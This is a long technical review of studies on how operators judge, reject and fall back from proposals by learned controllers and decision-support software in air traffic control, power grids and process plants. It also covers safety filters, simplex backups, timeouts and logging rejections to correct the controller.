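The display people like most may be the least useful for finding errors, because a display that is easy to understand helps them see what the software proposes more than judge whether the proposal is right. Hurter and colleagues had participants draw their own solutions, but they mainly report ratings and discussions, so their results do not establish which display led to the best decisions.

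The TAPAS project worked with learned controllers and Spanish operational staff. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes two prototypes, both of which used reinforcement learning. One planned ground delays a day ahead so that no part of the airspace became too crowded. It explained its choices through a decision tree trained to imitate it, the arrangement that gave misleading reasons in Dmitruka and Freivalds' power-grid experiment. The other resolved conflicts between aircraft in flight. It listed each conflict with a ranking of possible actions but did not explain how the policy had chosen them.

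The planners found the tree's explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to reach. They wanted to know how the solution would affect each part of the airspace, and did not need to see the algorithm's steps. They already relied on CASA, which assigns delays without explanation, and trusted it because it worked. The controllers handling conflicts also said they needed to know little more than the conflict, the best solution and the time available. Valle and colleagues collected these views through questionnaires, observation and discussion, so the views are evidence of what staff wanted but do not show whether it improved their decisions.

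Both groups of staff wanted to see an action's consequences more than the algorithm's reasoning. In TAPAS, the planners thought the reasoning would be more useful in training and certification. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its software lets instructors and controllers replay how it resolved each conflict, but the paper treats that much detail as an unnecessary burden during routine work.

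### Less checking

In a NASA study, explanations changed what people did before they decided. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots act as ground dispatchers and find new airports for aircraft that could not land as planned (*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*). Each pilot redirected six aircraft in each of six scenarios, under time pressure. Software recommended an airport and runway, and the pilots could follow the recommendation or choose another.

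The display showed the recommendation alone, the recommendation with its estimated probability of a successful landing, or both with the reasons behind the estimate. The best option's probability of success was between 0.8 and 1.0 for half the aircraft and between 0.4 and 0.65 for the other half.

Pilots' trust rose with the amount of explanation. Pilots who saw only the recommendation checked the weather reports or airport charts behind it in 62–65% of cases. Those who also saw the probability, with or without the reasons, checked in only 28–44% of cases (p = 0.015). Adding the reasons to the probability made no significant difference, which suggests that pilots checked less because they saw the probability.

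The pilots looked at alternative airports less often only when the display showed a low risk. They looked at alternatives in 37–38% of those cases, compared with 74% when the display showed no probability and 76–78% when it showed a high risk. They seem to have believed the software's estimate of the danger without assuming that it had found the best solution.

The paper's abstract reports that agreement with the recommendations rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Agreement was already between 73% and 95%, which left little room for it to rise. The study is therefore stronger evidence that explanations increased trust and reduced checking than that they increased agreement.

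Reduced checking did no harm here, because the software always recommended the best option it could find. Checking less also left the pilots more time for the riskier aircraft, but they relied on the software's own estimate to decide which aircraft those were. If the software had wrongly given a dangerous runway a probability of 0.95, the display would have discouraged the check that could expose the mistake. Pilots also complained that they had to open several menus to find the weather and the charts, so they might check more if this evidence appeared beside the recommendation.

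### Nuclear and chemical plants

Experiments with nuclear plant operators suggest that the effect of transparency depends on what the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room. In the first two, displays showed what automatic devices, such as interlocks that block unsafe operations, were doing to individual components, and crews performed better with these displays. In the third, automation carried out the steps of operating procedures and had its own display, and the benefit did not recur.

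A learned controller that chooses a sequence of switching actions is more like the procedure automation in the third experiment than like a single interlock. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. None of their experiments involved a learned policy, so this comparison is based on the kind of work the automation did.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 graduate students of chemical engineering on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group handled faults with on-screen procedures, and the other also had an AI system that named the likely cause and recommended what to do. (The paper gives group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.) A probabilistic model diagnosed the fault and selected the procedure, and a reinforcement-learning agent suggested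 the exact control setting. If the setting fell outside the probabilistic model's safe range, the participant saw only the range.

The group with AI support reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed action more accurately and reported less workload. It also scored lower on situational awareness, or how well participants understood the state of the plant and what would happen next, although the paper's abstract lists an increase. Eye tracking showed that participants with the AI concentrated more on its suggestions than on the procedures. Plant outcomes, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. When a second fault set off many alarms at once, the supported group became less accurate and reported more workload.

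Abbas and colleagues warn that such support could lead to over-reliance. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of an explanation from that of advice, because nobody received the same advice with less explanation. They also treated the AI's settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as human error, so an operator who correctly refused a bad setting would have scored worse than one who accepted it.

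### Which studies included bad advice

An experiment has to include bad advice to measure discrimination. If every proposal is sound, a participant who accepts everything without reading it makes no mistakes. Most of the experiments gave advice that was sound or that the researchers treated as sound:

| Study | Quality of the advice | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Westin and colleagues, MUFASA follow-up | It always solved the conflict, and participants knew this | Preferences among safe solutions |
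| Westin and colleagues, MAHALO | Models designed to keep aircraft apart; no deliberate faults described | Whether people notice a difference from their own preference |
| Hurter and colleagues, ARTIMATION | The best solution the algorithm found | Which display people prefer and say they understand |
| Sadler and colleagues, NASA | The best option the software could find | How much people check before deciding |
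| Abbas and colleagues, formaldehyde plant | Treated as optimal | How advice affects speed, accuracy and workload |
| Valle and colleagues, TAPAS | Normal operation, with deliberate malfunctions in some runs | Whether people notice a failing system and take over |

TAPAS comes closest to testing whether reviewers notice when a system goes wrong. In some runs, the researchers made the conflict-resolution prototype malfunction while it was carrying out its own solutions. The controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts themselves, which Valle and colleagues attribute to the controllers' training. The researchers do not give the number of runs or describe the malfunctions, and a system that stops working is much easier to notice than one that proposes a plausible but dangerous turn. The controllers were also supervising automatic actions, so the result does not show how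 well they would judge each action before approving it. The researchers did not compare displays, so it is unclear whether the information on the screen helped.

Project Bluebird, a British collaboration, provides evidence from mistakes that the researchers had not planted. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had air traffic controllers think aloud while they watched two software agents direct simulated traffic. Neither agent has a learned policy, since Hawk follows rules and Falcon uses optimisation. The display marked the other aircraft that each agent was taking into account and, for Falcon, also showed its planned routes.

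The controllers spotted weaknesses in the agents' reasoning. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers considered the 12-knot speed difference negligible. Without the marking, they might have seen an odd instruction and not known why Hawk gave it. They also criticised Hawk for continuing to steer an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation, which they could see from its behaviour alone. Falcon's full plans gave them more information but were harder to interpret.

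Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Their study had no comparison group without the display, and the controllers commented on the agents' actions without having to approve or refuse them. The study shows that experts can use visible reasoning to find fault with an agent, but it does not measure how many faults they miss.

An experiment can also test whether people understand an agent's actions without testing whether they can tell good actions from bad ones. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 members of the public, 37 with explanations and 33 without, tried to identify why a learned agent had done something undesirable. This tests understanding more directly than asking people whether they feel informed. But the participants already knew that something had gone wrong, which a reviewer has to discover.

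### Over-reliance and informed refusal

*Over-reliance* on automated advice means trusting it beyond what it can do, so that people accept mistakes they could have caught. Some researchers fear that explanations encourage this, because a fluent reason makes advice look well founded. Westin and colleagues cite earlier work in which good explanations raised trust and also concealed automation errors. They also cite an experiment with a diagnostic aid that was wrong in 20% of cases, in which one group of undergraduates mostly agreed with the aid even when it was wrong. This experiment shows over-reliance but does not show that explanations cause it.

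An explanation causes over-reliance only if it raises trust, the extra trust reduces checking, and the reduced checking leads reviewers to accept bad advice. NASA's study supports the first two steps but could not test the third, because the software always recommended the best option it could find. In MAHALO and the Delft experiments, acceptance did not rise with more explanation and agreement sometimes fell, which counts against the idea that more explanation always makes people more compliant.

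The opposing argument is that explanations support *informed refusal* by giving reviewers the information they need to reject an action for a good reason. Westin and colleagues draw this conclusion from MAHALO. They argue that designers should judge transparency by whether it helps people decide if a solution suits the situation, and that a fall in acceptance can therefore be a success. Bluebird also supports this argument, because its controllers could say which aircraft Hawk had wrongly treated as a risk.

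Neither study shows that people rejected the actions they should have rejected. MAHALO's air traffic controllers moved away from advice when its passing distance differed from their own, but the optimised advice aimed to keep aircraft more than the required 5 nautical miles apart in every scene. The controllers were detecting disagreement with their own judgement, which reveals an error only when that judgement is better than the software's. An explanation that makes disagreement easier to see could therefore increase false rejections as well as correct ones.

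Reviewers may also accept advice even when they see a reason to refuse it. Two respondents in the MUFASA follow-up had accepted advice they disagreed with, and TAPAS controllers tended to do the same as long as the advice solved the conflict. This is sensible when the advice is safe and time is short. It becomes dangerous if reviewers get used to setting their objections aside, because they may also do so when an objection is correct. In ARTIMATION, experts tended to assume that their own solution was better, while students treated the software's solution as equal to their own and more often doubted their own when the two differed.

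Making the advice more conformal, so that it imitates what the reviewer would do, would not solve the problem. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude from MAHALO that people do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing, but a reviewer is there for the cases in which it is not. Advice that imitates the reviewer will also repeat the reviewer's mistakes, which the reviewer is least likely to notice. Cocchioni and colleagues advise against making imitation the main goal, and recommend that a system explain why its solution is better when it departs from the person's preference. Controllers may not ask for that explanation, though, since only four of the eight whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed wanted one when they disagreed with the advice.

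The evidence suggests that an explanation's effect on reviewers depends on its content. In NASA's study, a single reassuring number reduced checking. In MAHALO, a concrete quantity that controllers could compare with their own standard seems to have prompted some of them to change the advice. The evidence does not establish that explanations generally cause over-reliance, or that they generally help people refuse bad actions.

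For the overloaded line, a message that the switching has a 96% chance of success would resemble NASA's display, and the operator might approve the switching without looking further. Showing the two predicted loads, 94% now and 118% if the neighbouring line fails, would let the operator check the action against the rule that the grid must survive the loss of any one component. That check works only if the predicted loads are right, and if a faulty sensor has distorted them, a clearer explanation would make the wrong figures easier to believe.

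## What happens after a rejection

The operator of the overloaded line rejects the proposed switching because the line would reach 118% of its rating if the neighbouring line failed. The rejection leaves the line at 112%, so something else has to reduce the load in the remaining time. The next step for the operator and the system depends on whether the action was wrong, the explanation was wrong, or both.

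### Four combinations of action and explanation

Call an action *sound* if it deals with the problem without creating an unacceptable risk. Call an explanation *sound* if it is faithful and gives the reviewer enough information to judge the action. There are then four combinations, each with its own response:

| | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound action | Accept the action | Keep the action and ask for a new explanation; if time is short, accept on the strength of a simulation and report the explanation as faulty |
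| Unsound action | Reject the action, and correct the mistake that the explanation reveals before asking for another | Reject the action and use a fallback that does not depend on the controller |

Suppose a different switching action would bring the line down to 93% and keep it within its rating after the loss of any other component, but the explanation names a substation that the action doesn't affect. Rejecting the action would replace a good remedy with a generation change that costs €20,000, while a new explanation would take about 20 seconds.

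In the faulty-sensor case, the explanation accurately gives the controller's reason, but the action is unsound. If the operator asks for another action before anyone corrects the reading, the controller will base the new action on the same false figure.

Reviewers don't know in advance whether the action and its explanation are each sound. A poor explanation leaves them without evidence about the action but doesn't show that the action is bad, so they need another way to check it, such as a simulation. If neither the explanation nor a simulation supports the action in time, the operator should reject it. Separate buttons for rejecting the action and rejecting the explanation would let the system respond correctly to each.

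Reviewers also reject sound actions with sound explanations because they prefer a different action. In *Pilot Confidence with ATC Automation using Cockpit Situation Display Tools*, Ligda, Johnson and colleagues had 12 airline-qualified pilots judge software's proposals for avoiding other aircraft. The pilots rated 115 of 384 proposals (30%) as marginal, poor or unacceptable. Of the 117 reasons that the researchers could classify, 57 concerned efficiency, 26 safety, 23 a preference for another kind of manoeuvre, and 11 the manoeuvre's comfort or severity. The software's forecasts contained no errors, so the study does not show whether pilots would catch a faulty proposal.

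### The reviewer's options

A reviewer can modify an action to keep the useful part. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list modification alongside acceptance and rejection, and MAHALO's air traffic controllers could change a proposed heading by a few degrees. But a modified action is a new one, so the original explanation may no longer apply and the software has to repeat the safety check. In *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues describe a 2012 NASA simulation that included such a check. When air traffic controllers adjusted a proposed route, the display immediately showed whether the new route would cause another conflict.

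Asking for another action works better if the reviewer can specify what they want. Controllers using NASA's auto-resolver could ask for a change of altitude, a change of route, a solution that moved a particular aircraft, or any solution at all. The tool treated these requests as preferences and departed from them if it could not find a conflict-free solution that met them. The grid operator could similarly ask for a remedy that puts no extra power on the neighbouring line.

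More explanation helps if it adds information that could change the decision. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, designed an assistant that gives a short reason with each proposal and more detail on request. They wanted its explanations to cover what will happen if the air traffic controller does nothing, which anyone considering a rejection needs to know.

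Reviewers can also pass the decision to someone else. On the rating scale that Ligda and colleagues used, a pilot who found a proposal unacceptable would reject it and work out a new one with air traffic control. The problem continues while the second person learns about it, so the system may have to start a fallback in the meantime.

Finally, the reviewer can take manual control of all or part of the system. In the most automated part of NASA's simulation, software resolved conflicts by itself, but air traffic controllers could switch it off for selected aircraft and handle those themselves. A grid operator could likewise take over one substation and leave the learned controller running elsewhere.

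### What controllers did after rejecting advice at NASA

Homola, Morey and colleagues analysed a less automated part of the same simulation in *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*. Traffic was about 50% heavier than normal. Half the aircraft could receive instructions by data link, and controllers had to speak to the rest by radio. Five experienced participants each controlled one block of airspace, or *sector*, in six 40-minute runs. They could ignore the auto-resolver, or ask it for a solution and then accept, modify or reject it.

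The controllers made 354 requests, and in 72 cases (20%) the tool found no solution within its limits. After excluding interrupted, repeated and accidental requests, the researchers had 258 solutions to analyse. The controllers accepted 118 (46%) and rejected 140 (54%). The analysis has no separate count of modified solutions.

Controllers rejected solutions more often when accepting them meant extra work. They rejected 74% of solutions for aircraft they had to instruct by radio, compared with 47% for aircraft with a data link. The figures were 75% for aircraft under another controller's responsibility and 51% for their own. They rejected 67% of solutions to conflicts predicted outside their sector and 45% for those predicted inside it. The study compared these factors one at a time, so it does not show how much each contributed.

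Homola and colleagues then used video, voice recordings and flight paths to find out what happened after each rejection. Most often, the controller tried moving the other aircraft. The second most common response was a different kind of manoeuvre, often a change of altitude instead of route. The third was to let the conflict develop until the aircraft passed to the next controller. Sometimes another controller's action solved the problem, or the predicted conflict disappeared without anyone acting.

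A second proposal may need to be a different type of change from the first. Mercer and colleagues found that when NASA's software worked alone, it rarely changed an aircraft's altitude, while controllers in the same conditions did so for about a quarter or more of conflicts of the most common types. If a controller rejects a change of route because they want a change of altitude, a slightly different route doesn't help.

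Despite the high rejection rate, controllers rated their confidence in the tool's solutions at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and their use of it stayed steady over the six runs. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers sometimes requested a solution to see how a new route would interact with other traffic, not necessarily to use it. However, these controllers had requested every solution. Reviewing unrequested advisories would take up much more of operators' time, for little benefit if they rejected 54% of them.

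In one conflict, a controller asked the auto-resolver for a solution three times and got none. Another controller, who was responsible for the airspace, did not use the tool, and the two aircraft came closer than the rules allow. The case shows why a fallback must not depend on the software finding another answer, although Homola and colleagues do not blame the tool for the aircraft getting too close.

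### Repeated objections in the FAA's study

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, tested another advisory tool with 12 air traffic controllers (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013, *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*). The controllers worked in pairs, one at the radar and one assisting. The tool ranked changes of altitude, heading and speed, and it was available to both controllers, only to the assistant, or to neither. During each 50-minute run, traffic rose to 150% of the number of aircraft that would normally trigger an alert for the sector.

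The advisories did not significantly change workload or the time and distance aircraft flew. Controllers had fewer short-term conflict alerts with the tool, which suggests they dealt with conflicts earlier.

The tool did not account for the convention that eastbound aircraft normally fly at odd-numbered levels and westbound aircraft at even-numbered ones, so it sometimes recommended a level for the wrong direction. When it did, controllers chose their own. In the one example Hah and colleagues timed, a controller rejected the recommended altitude after 13.5 seconds and sent a different one at 32.1 seconds. The researchers put the lost time at about 20 seconds.

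Controllers also objected to solutions that turned an aircraft in front of crossing traffic. These solutions could be valid, but controllers prefer to turn one aircraft behind the other, so that the two stay apart even if the controller has to attend to something else for a few minutes. Controllers have good reason to reject an action that is safe only while someone keeps watching it.

All 12 controllers said they had received too little training with the tool. Hah and colleagues did not analyse how the controllers handled the solutions it offered, so their study identifies reasons for rejection but gives no rejection rate. Neither their paper nor NASA's describes a learned policy, whose errors might be harder to recognise than a wrong-way altitude.

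### Six fallbacks

The system also needs a default response to a rejection, because the operator may have no time to choose one. Designers can choose from six main responses and combine them in sequence.

The simplest response to a rejection is to hold the last setting, so that valves, switches and generators stay as they are. This is safe if the system can remain in its present state until someone makes a better decision. Suppose a water tank contains 240 cubic metres, must keep at least 120, and loses 30 an hour while the pumps are off. If the operator rejects a proposal to start a pump, the pumps can stay off for four hours. Holding the setting fails when the present state is the problem, as with an overloaded power line or two aircraft on converging headings.

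Software can instead remove the rejected action from the controller's ranking and simulate the next-best actions in turn until one passes a safety check. This works if the operator's objection applied only to the rejected action. But the next action may put power on the same neighbouring line or rely on the same faulty sensor, and the list may run out. If the system carries out the next action without a new review, the operator has, by rejecting one action, authorised another they have never seen.

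A conventional controller, such as a PID loop or a fixed rule, can take over if the plant is within the range for which engineers tuned the controller. A PID controller adds up past errors, and if it keeps doing so while another controller runs the plant, its output may jump when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the standby controller track the setting in use. Some tasks, such as controlling the tank level in Bye's example, have no adequate conventional controller.

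A *safety filter* leaves the learned controller in charge but restricts what it can do. For example, the shield that Rieder and colleagues describe allows only the least dangerous action if no available action meets its risk limit. With a limit of 1% and actions that carry risks of 2%, 3% and 8%, it would allow the 2% action. Designers can also specify a fixed emergency action for this situation, such as braking a vehicle or landing an aircraft.

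A filter fails if its model estimates the risks incorrectly. It also limits the risk of each decision separately, so risk can accumulate over many decisions. If a controller took an independent 1% risk of a violation at each of 50 decisions, the probability of at least one violation would be about 40%.

Handing control to the operator is safe if the operator has the time, information and practice to use it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want people to have the most detailed level of control available after a fault in a highly automated system. An operator who is suddenly given control of hundreds of individual switches may still be unable to find a remedy before the deadline.

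Shutting down after a rejection works for equipment that is safe when stopped, such as a pump when there is already enough water in storage. It is a poor fallback when people depend on the service or when stopping moves the problem elsewhere. For example, disconnecting an overloaded power line would protect that line, but its power would flow onto other lines and could overload them.

### A simple controller that can take over

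Engineers can make the switch to a conventional controller more dependable by using the *simplex architecture*. A complex controller, which may be learned, normally runs the plant while a much simpler one stands by. Engineers verify that the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits from any state in a range called the *recoverable region*. A monitor tracks the plant's state and switches to the simple controller before the plant can leave this region. Engineers therefore do not have to prove that the learned controller is safe.

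The switching point must allow for what could happen between two checks and while the backup takes effect. For a tank that must not overflow, engineers can calculate it as

h_switch = h_max − v(d + τ) − ε

where h_max is the highest permitted level, v the fastest rate at which the level can rise, d the time between checks, τ the time the backup needs to stop the rise, and ε the largest error in the measurement. Suppose the limit is 5 metres and the level can rise by 1 centimetre per second. The monitor checks every 10 seconds, the inlet valve takes 60 seconds to close, and the sensor may be wrong by 5 centimetres. The level could rise by 70 centimetres after a check, so the monitor has to switch at 4.25 metres (5 − 0.70 − 0.05).

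A lower switching point adds safety but uses the simple controller more often, which loses some of the benefit of the learned one. A higher point removes the guarantee. Engineers also need a separate threshold for switching back, for example 4 metres, because otherwise the two controllers could alternate rapidly around 4.25 metres. Veyrié and colleagues take the same precaution with their assistant, using different thresholds for increasing and reducing how much it does on its own initiative. They also set a minimum time in each mode.

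A rejection can also trigger the backup, so an operator who distrusts the learned controller can replace it before the monitor would. The switch has to happen while the plant is still in the recoverable region. The guarantee also depends on equipment both controllers share. If the valve sticks, neither controller can stop the water, and if the sensor reads 80 centimetres too low, the monitor switches after the tank has passed its limit. The recoverable region is much harder to calculate for a large power grid than for a single tank because so many lines and generators affect one another.

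### The overloaded line after the rejection

Suppose the operator rejects the switching five minutes after the overload begins. The line can bear the load for another ten minutes. With invented figures, these are some of the possible responses:

| Response | Takes full effect at | Load on the line | Load if the neighbouring line then fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the present settings | Never | 112% until protection disconnects the line at 15:00 | 124% | The neighbouring line rises to 131% after the disconnection |
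| Review and accept another switching action | 12:20 | 97% | 109% | Almost none |
| Change generation by a fixed rule | 13:00 | 90% | 99% | €20,000 |
| Have the operator plan a generation change by hand | 17:00 | 90%, but two minutes too late | 99% | €20,000 |
| Cut off some customers | 7:00 | 98% | 110% | 6,000 homes lose power |

Doing nothing is the worst option here because it ends with one line disconnected and another at 131%. The operator's screen should therefore list it with its consequences, like any other option.

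A safety filter has to apply the same test to inaction as to commands. Suppose it blocks any action that would leave a line above its rating after a single failure. It would block the second switching action, which would leave a line at 109% after a failure. But if it tested only commands, it would let the line stay at 112%, rising to 124% after a failure, even though the blocked action would have been an improvement.

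The best default here is to start the generation change as soon as the operator rejects the switching. If the system first offers the second switching action, its explanation is ready at 5:20 and a three-minute review ends at 8:20. If the operator then rejects that action too, the generation change would finish at 16:20, which is too late. The operator would have to judge the second action in 1 minute 40 seconds to leave enough time for the generation change.

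Planning the change by hand takes four minutes in this example, so the manual option misses the deadline. A prepared plan that the operator could start within a minute would finish by 14:00. Cutting off customers takes two minutes, so it remains available until 13:00 if everything else fails.

### When nobody answers

If a reviewer is busy with another alarm and does not answer a proposal in time, the system can treat the silence as approval or rejection.

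In the study by Ligda and colleagues, pilots had 90 seconds to deal with each conflict, after which the proposed solution became void, so a timeout counted as a rejection. Nine of the 12 wanted longer for some conflicts, and most said they would have considered more alternatives with extra time. The trial ended at the deadline, but in a real flight the aircraft would still be heading towards each other. A timeout that counts as a rejection therefore has to start a fallback, because if it only cancels the proposal, the system holds its last setting by default.

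The assistant designed by Veyrié and colleagues treats an air traffic controller's silence as a rejection in one mode and as approval in another. In the first mode, it recommends a task and waits for the controller's approval. In the second, more active mode, it announces that it will take over a task and goes ahead unless the controller objects. It can take over only routine tasks, such as changing the code that identifies an aircraft on radar, and never the separation of aircraft.

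The prototype gave controllers five seconds to object. In the last design workshop, expert controllers called this "much too short" and preferred 10 or, ideally, 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before the assistant started it. Only two expert controllers took part in that workshop, and nobody measured how often people managed to object in time, so these figures are a starting point for testing.

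An operator who does not respond to a proposal may also be postponing the decision. Veyrié and colleagues note that an air traffic controller may deliberately delay an instruction, for example to keep several landing orders possible or to wait for a pilot's reply. A button for deferring a proposal would distinguish a deliberate delay from a missed message, though in the case of the overloaded line, the operator could not defer for more than seven minutes.

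A rough calculation can help to choose between the rules. Suppose the fallback is always safe and costs C, a sound proposal costs almost nothing, and an unsound one causes harm H. If a proportion q of the unanswered proposals are unsound, treating silence as a yes costs less on average when

q × H < C

With a fallback that costs €20,000 and possible harm of €5 million, executing an unanswered proposal has a lower expected cost than the fallback only if q, the probability that the proposal causes that harm, is below 0.4%, or 1 in 250. This probability should be estimated for unanswered proposals rather than for all proposals, because operators are most likely to leave proposals unanswered during a disturbance, when the controller may also be least reliable. Executing unanswered proposals also replaces approval before action with supervision during operation, with a short delay.

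### Repeated rejections

After a rejection, a controller may calculate that the same action is still the best and propose it again. Repeated proposals weaken the protection that review provides. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of unsound proposals. If the system presents the same unsound action five times and each decision is independent, the reviewer has a 67% chance of accepting it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Real decisions are not independent. A reviewer who has spotted a fault will probably remember it, but fatigue and time pressure make later acceptance more likely.

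The system should therefore withhold a rejected action until something relevant changes, such as the load on the neighbouring line, and show the reviewer what has changed. It also needs a limit on further proposals during the same event. For the overloaded line, the limit comes from the time available, because a second full review uses up the time margin for the generation change.

When reviewers keep rejecting the same kind of action for weeks, somebody has to correct the tool. The FAA's air traffic controllers would have kept refusing wrong-way altitudes for as long as the tool recommended them. Until engineers have corrected it, perhaps by retraining a learned controller, a company can block that class of action. But a simple count of rejections is a poor basis for suspending the whole system. NASA's air traffic controllers rejected more than half of the solutions they saw and still valued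 the tool, and the rejection rate varied considerably between sectors.

### Handover and the loss of manual skill

Manual control is a weak fallback if operators rarely use it. Suppose a controller makes ten proposals a day, operators reject 2% of them, and five teams share the reviews equally. Each team would reject a proposal about once every 25 days, and only some of those rejections would lead to manual control. Operators would get even less practice with a better controller, because they would reject fewer of its proposals.

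Veyrié and colleagues cite earlier research linking poorly designed automation to complacency, reduced situational awareness and loss of skill. In their last workshop, the controllers recommended using the assistant in moderation so that staff would keep their skills. This warning comes from experienced people and does not measure how quickly skills decline. A company can schedule periods of manual operation in quiet conditions and have staff practise rejections in a simulator, including cases where the usual fallback fails.

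Operators also need to know what they are taking over. The human controllers in the workshops wanted a symbol beside any value that the assistant had changed, and about five minutes' notice before its mode changed. A rejection during an emergency gives no such notice, so the display should show at handover which actions are under way, which settings the learned controller has changed and how much time is left. An operator who doesn't know that a generator is already ramping up at the learned controller's command may order the same increase again.

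A person who takes control can still have the software's help. In the manual mode that Veyrié and colleagues designed, the human controller does all the tasks while the assistant continues to monitor and inform. A grid operator could similarly reject a learned controller's proposals but keep its forecasts and alarms, unless the operator rejected the proposals because the learned controller's data were wrong.

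### When the reviewer and the safety filter disagree

A control room where an operator and a safety filter both check the controller's proposed actions has to decide what happens when they disagree. The cautious rule is that either can stop an action, because the operator may know about a storm or a maintenance crew that the filter's model leaves out, and the filter may have calculated a failure case that the operator missed.

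The rule is less clear when the filter blocks an operator's own action. The filter may be using an old line rating or a reading that the operator knows is false. An absolute block would then prevent the right remedy, but a one-click override would make the filter little more than a warning. A company can prohibit anyone from overriding certain limits, such as those that prevent immediate damage to equipment, and let operators exceed planning margins for a limited time with a second person's agreement.

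Explaining why a move was blocked helps settle the disagreement. In Rieder and colleagues' frozen-lake test, the risk of the blocked move was only slightly above the limit. A person who sees the risk, the limit and the sequence of events behind them can tell that the case is marginal and look for a wrong assumption, which they could not do if the display only called the move unsafe.

The operator may also reject the only action that the filter allows. In the example where the lowest available risk was 2%, the filter permits the lowest-risk action even though it exceeds the 1% limit, and an operator could reasonably refuse it. No permitted action then remains, but the process continues, so designers have to choose a final default in advance and test it against the same deadline as every other fallback.

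## Recording rejections and using them to correct the controller

The operator of the overloaded line has rejected the switching, and the generation change is under way. Unless someone finds out why the controller proposed the switching, the controller will probably propose it again the next time the line overloads. To correct the controller, an engineer who was not in the control room needs a record that still makes sense weeks later.

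### What to record

| Field | What to store | The overloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The controller's inputs and their times, plus anything relevant it did not receive | Line at 112%, neighbouring line at 80% |
| Action | The proposal and the version of the policy that made it | Switching at one substation |
| Explanation | Exactly what the screen showed | Predicted loads of 94%, and 118% if the neighbouring line fails |
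| Response | Accept, modify, reject, defer or no answer, and the time taken | Rejected at 5:00 |
| Stated reason | A category and the reviewer's own words | Unsafe after a single failure |
| Fallback | What the system did instead, and who or what started it | Generation change, started automatically |
| Outcome | What happened afterwards, including the cost | 90% at 13:00, €20,000, neighbouring line stayed in service |

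Accepted proposals should be recorded in the same way as rejected ones, to show how often each kind of action is rejected. Twelve rejections of one kind of switching are alarming out of 15 proposals, but not out of 600.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for clinicians who override an AI system's treatment recommendations. The record includes the clinician's identity and the patient's later health, but not the clinician's reason, which software has to infer from patterns across many overrides. A control room with only a few rejections a week can ask the reviewer for the reason each time.

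The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A grid company should keep them longer, because if it deleted them after six months, it could not compare this winter's rejections with last winter's.

### Sorting rejections by cause

An engineer who did not build the controller can sort each rejection in four steps:

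1. Replay the proposal in a simulator with the inputs the controller had, including the failure cases. If it breaks a limit, the action was unsafe.
2. If it passes, correct any false readings, add what the operator knew, and replay it. If it now breaks a limit, the controller lacked information.
3. Whatever the result, change the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the controller's choice responds as the explanation predicts. If not, the explanation was unfaithful.
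4. If the action and explanation pass every test, show the case to several other operators without revealing the original decision. If they disagree with one another, the rejection probably reflects a personal preference. If they all reject the action, the tests have probably missed something and the case stays open.

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Block that kind of action, then correct the reward or retrain the policy |
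| Unfaithful explanation | Repair or replace the explanation method and leave the policy alone |
| Missing information | Repair the sensor or add the input; if the reviewer was the one who lacked it, add it to the display |
| Personal preference | Leave the policy alone, and consider showing more than one option |

The rejected switching fails step 1. The faulty-sensor proposal passes step 1 but fails step 2. If engineers labelled that proposal unsafe and retrained the policy, the controller would learn to avoid an action that is sound whenever the sensor reading is correct.

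Two of the causes of rejection that Singh and colleagues list have little to do with the quality of a recommendation. Clinicians may lack the time or staff to follow it, or they may lack the skill. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start a recommended heart-failure drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that learns from the majority will stop recommending the right treatment, an error that Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. Grid operators might similarly refuse a switching sequence they have never practised. Those operators need training, and engineers should keep their rejections out of the data the controller learns from.

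### Adding a constraint or changing the reward

Grammatopoulou, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2020) tried both of these methods in a water-supply study, *A Multi-step and Resilient Predictive Q-learning Algorithm for IoT*. They divided Arlington County, Virginia, into 119 neighbourhoods and trained software to route water from the Potomac river to an airport. They used records of 1,816 real leaks. The software used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the total penalty for each possible step, here sending water from one neighbourhood to the next.

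In their scenario, children are falling ill with gastroenteritis and the operators suspect that the water in some neighbourhoods is contaminated. Laboratory tests will take hours, and the leak records contain no sign of the problem. The operators can tell the software in two ways. Under *reward shaping*, they add their own values to those from the environment:

R = R_A + R_H

R_A comes from the leak data and R_H from the operator. Under *action pruning*, the operator removes suspect neighbourhoods from the steps available to the software, which receives a large penalty if it tries to use them.

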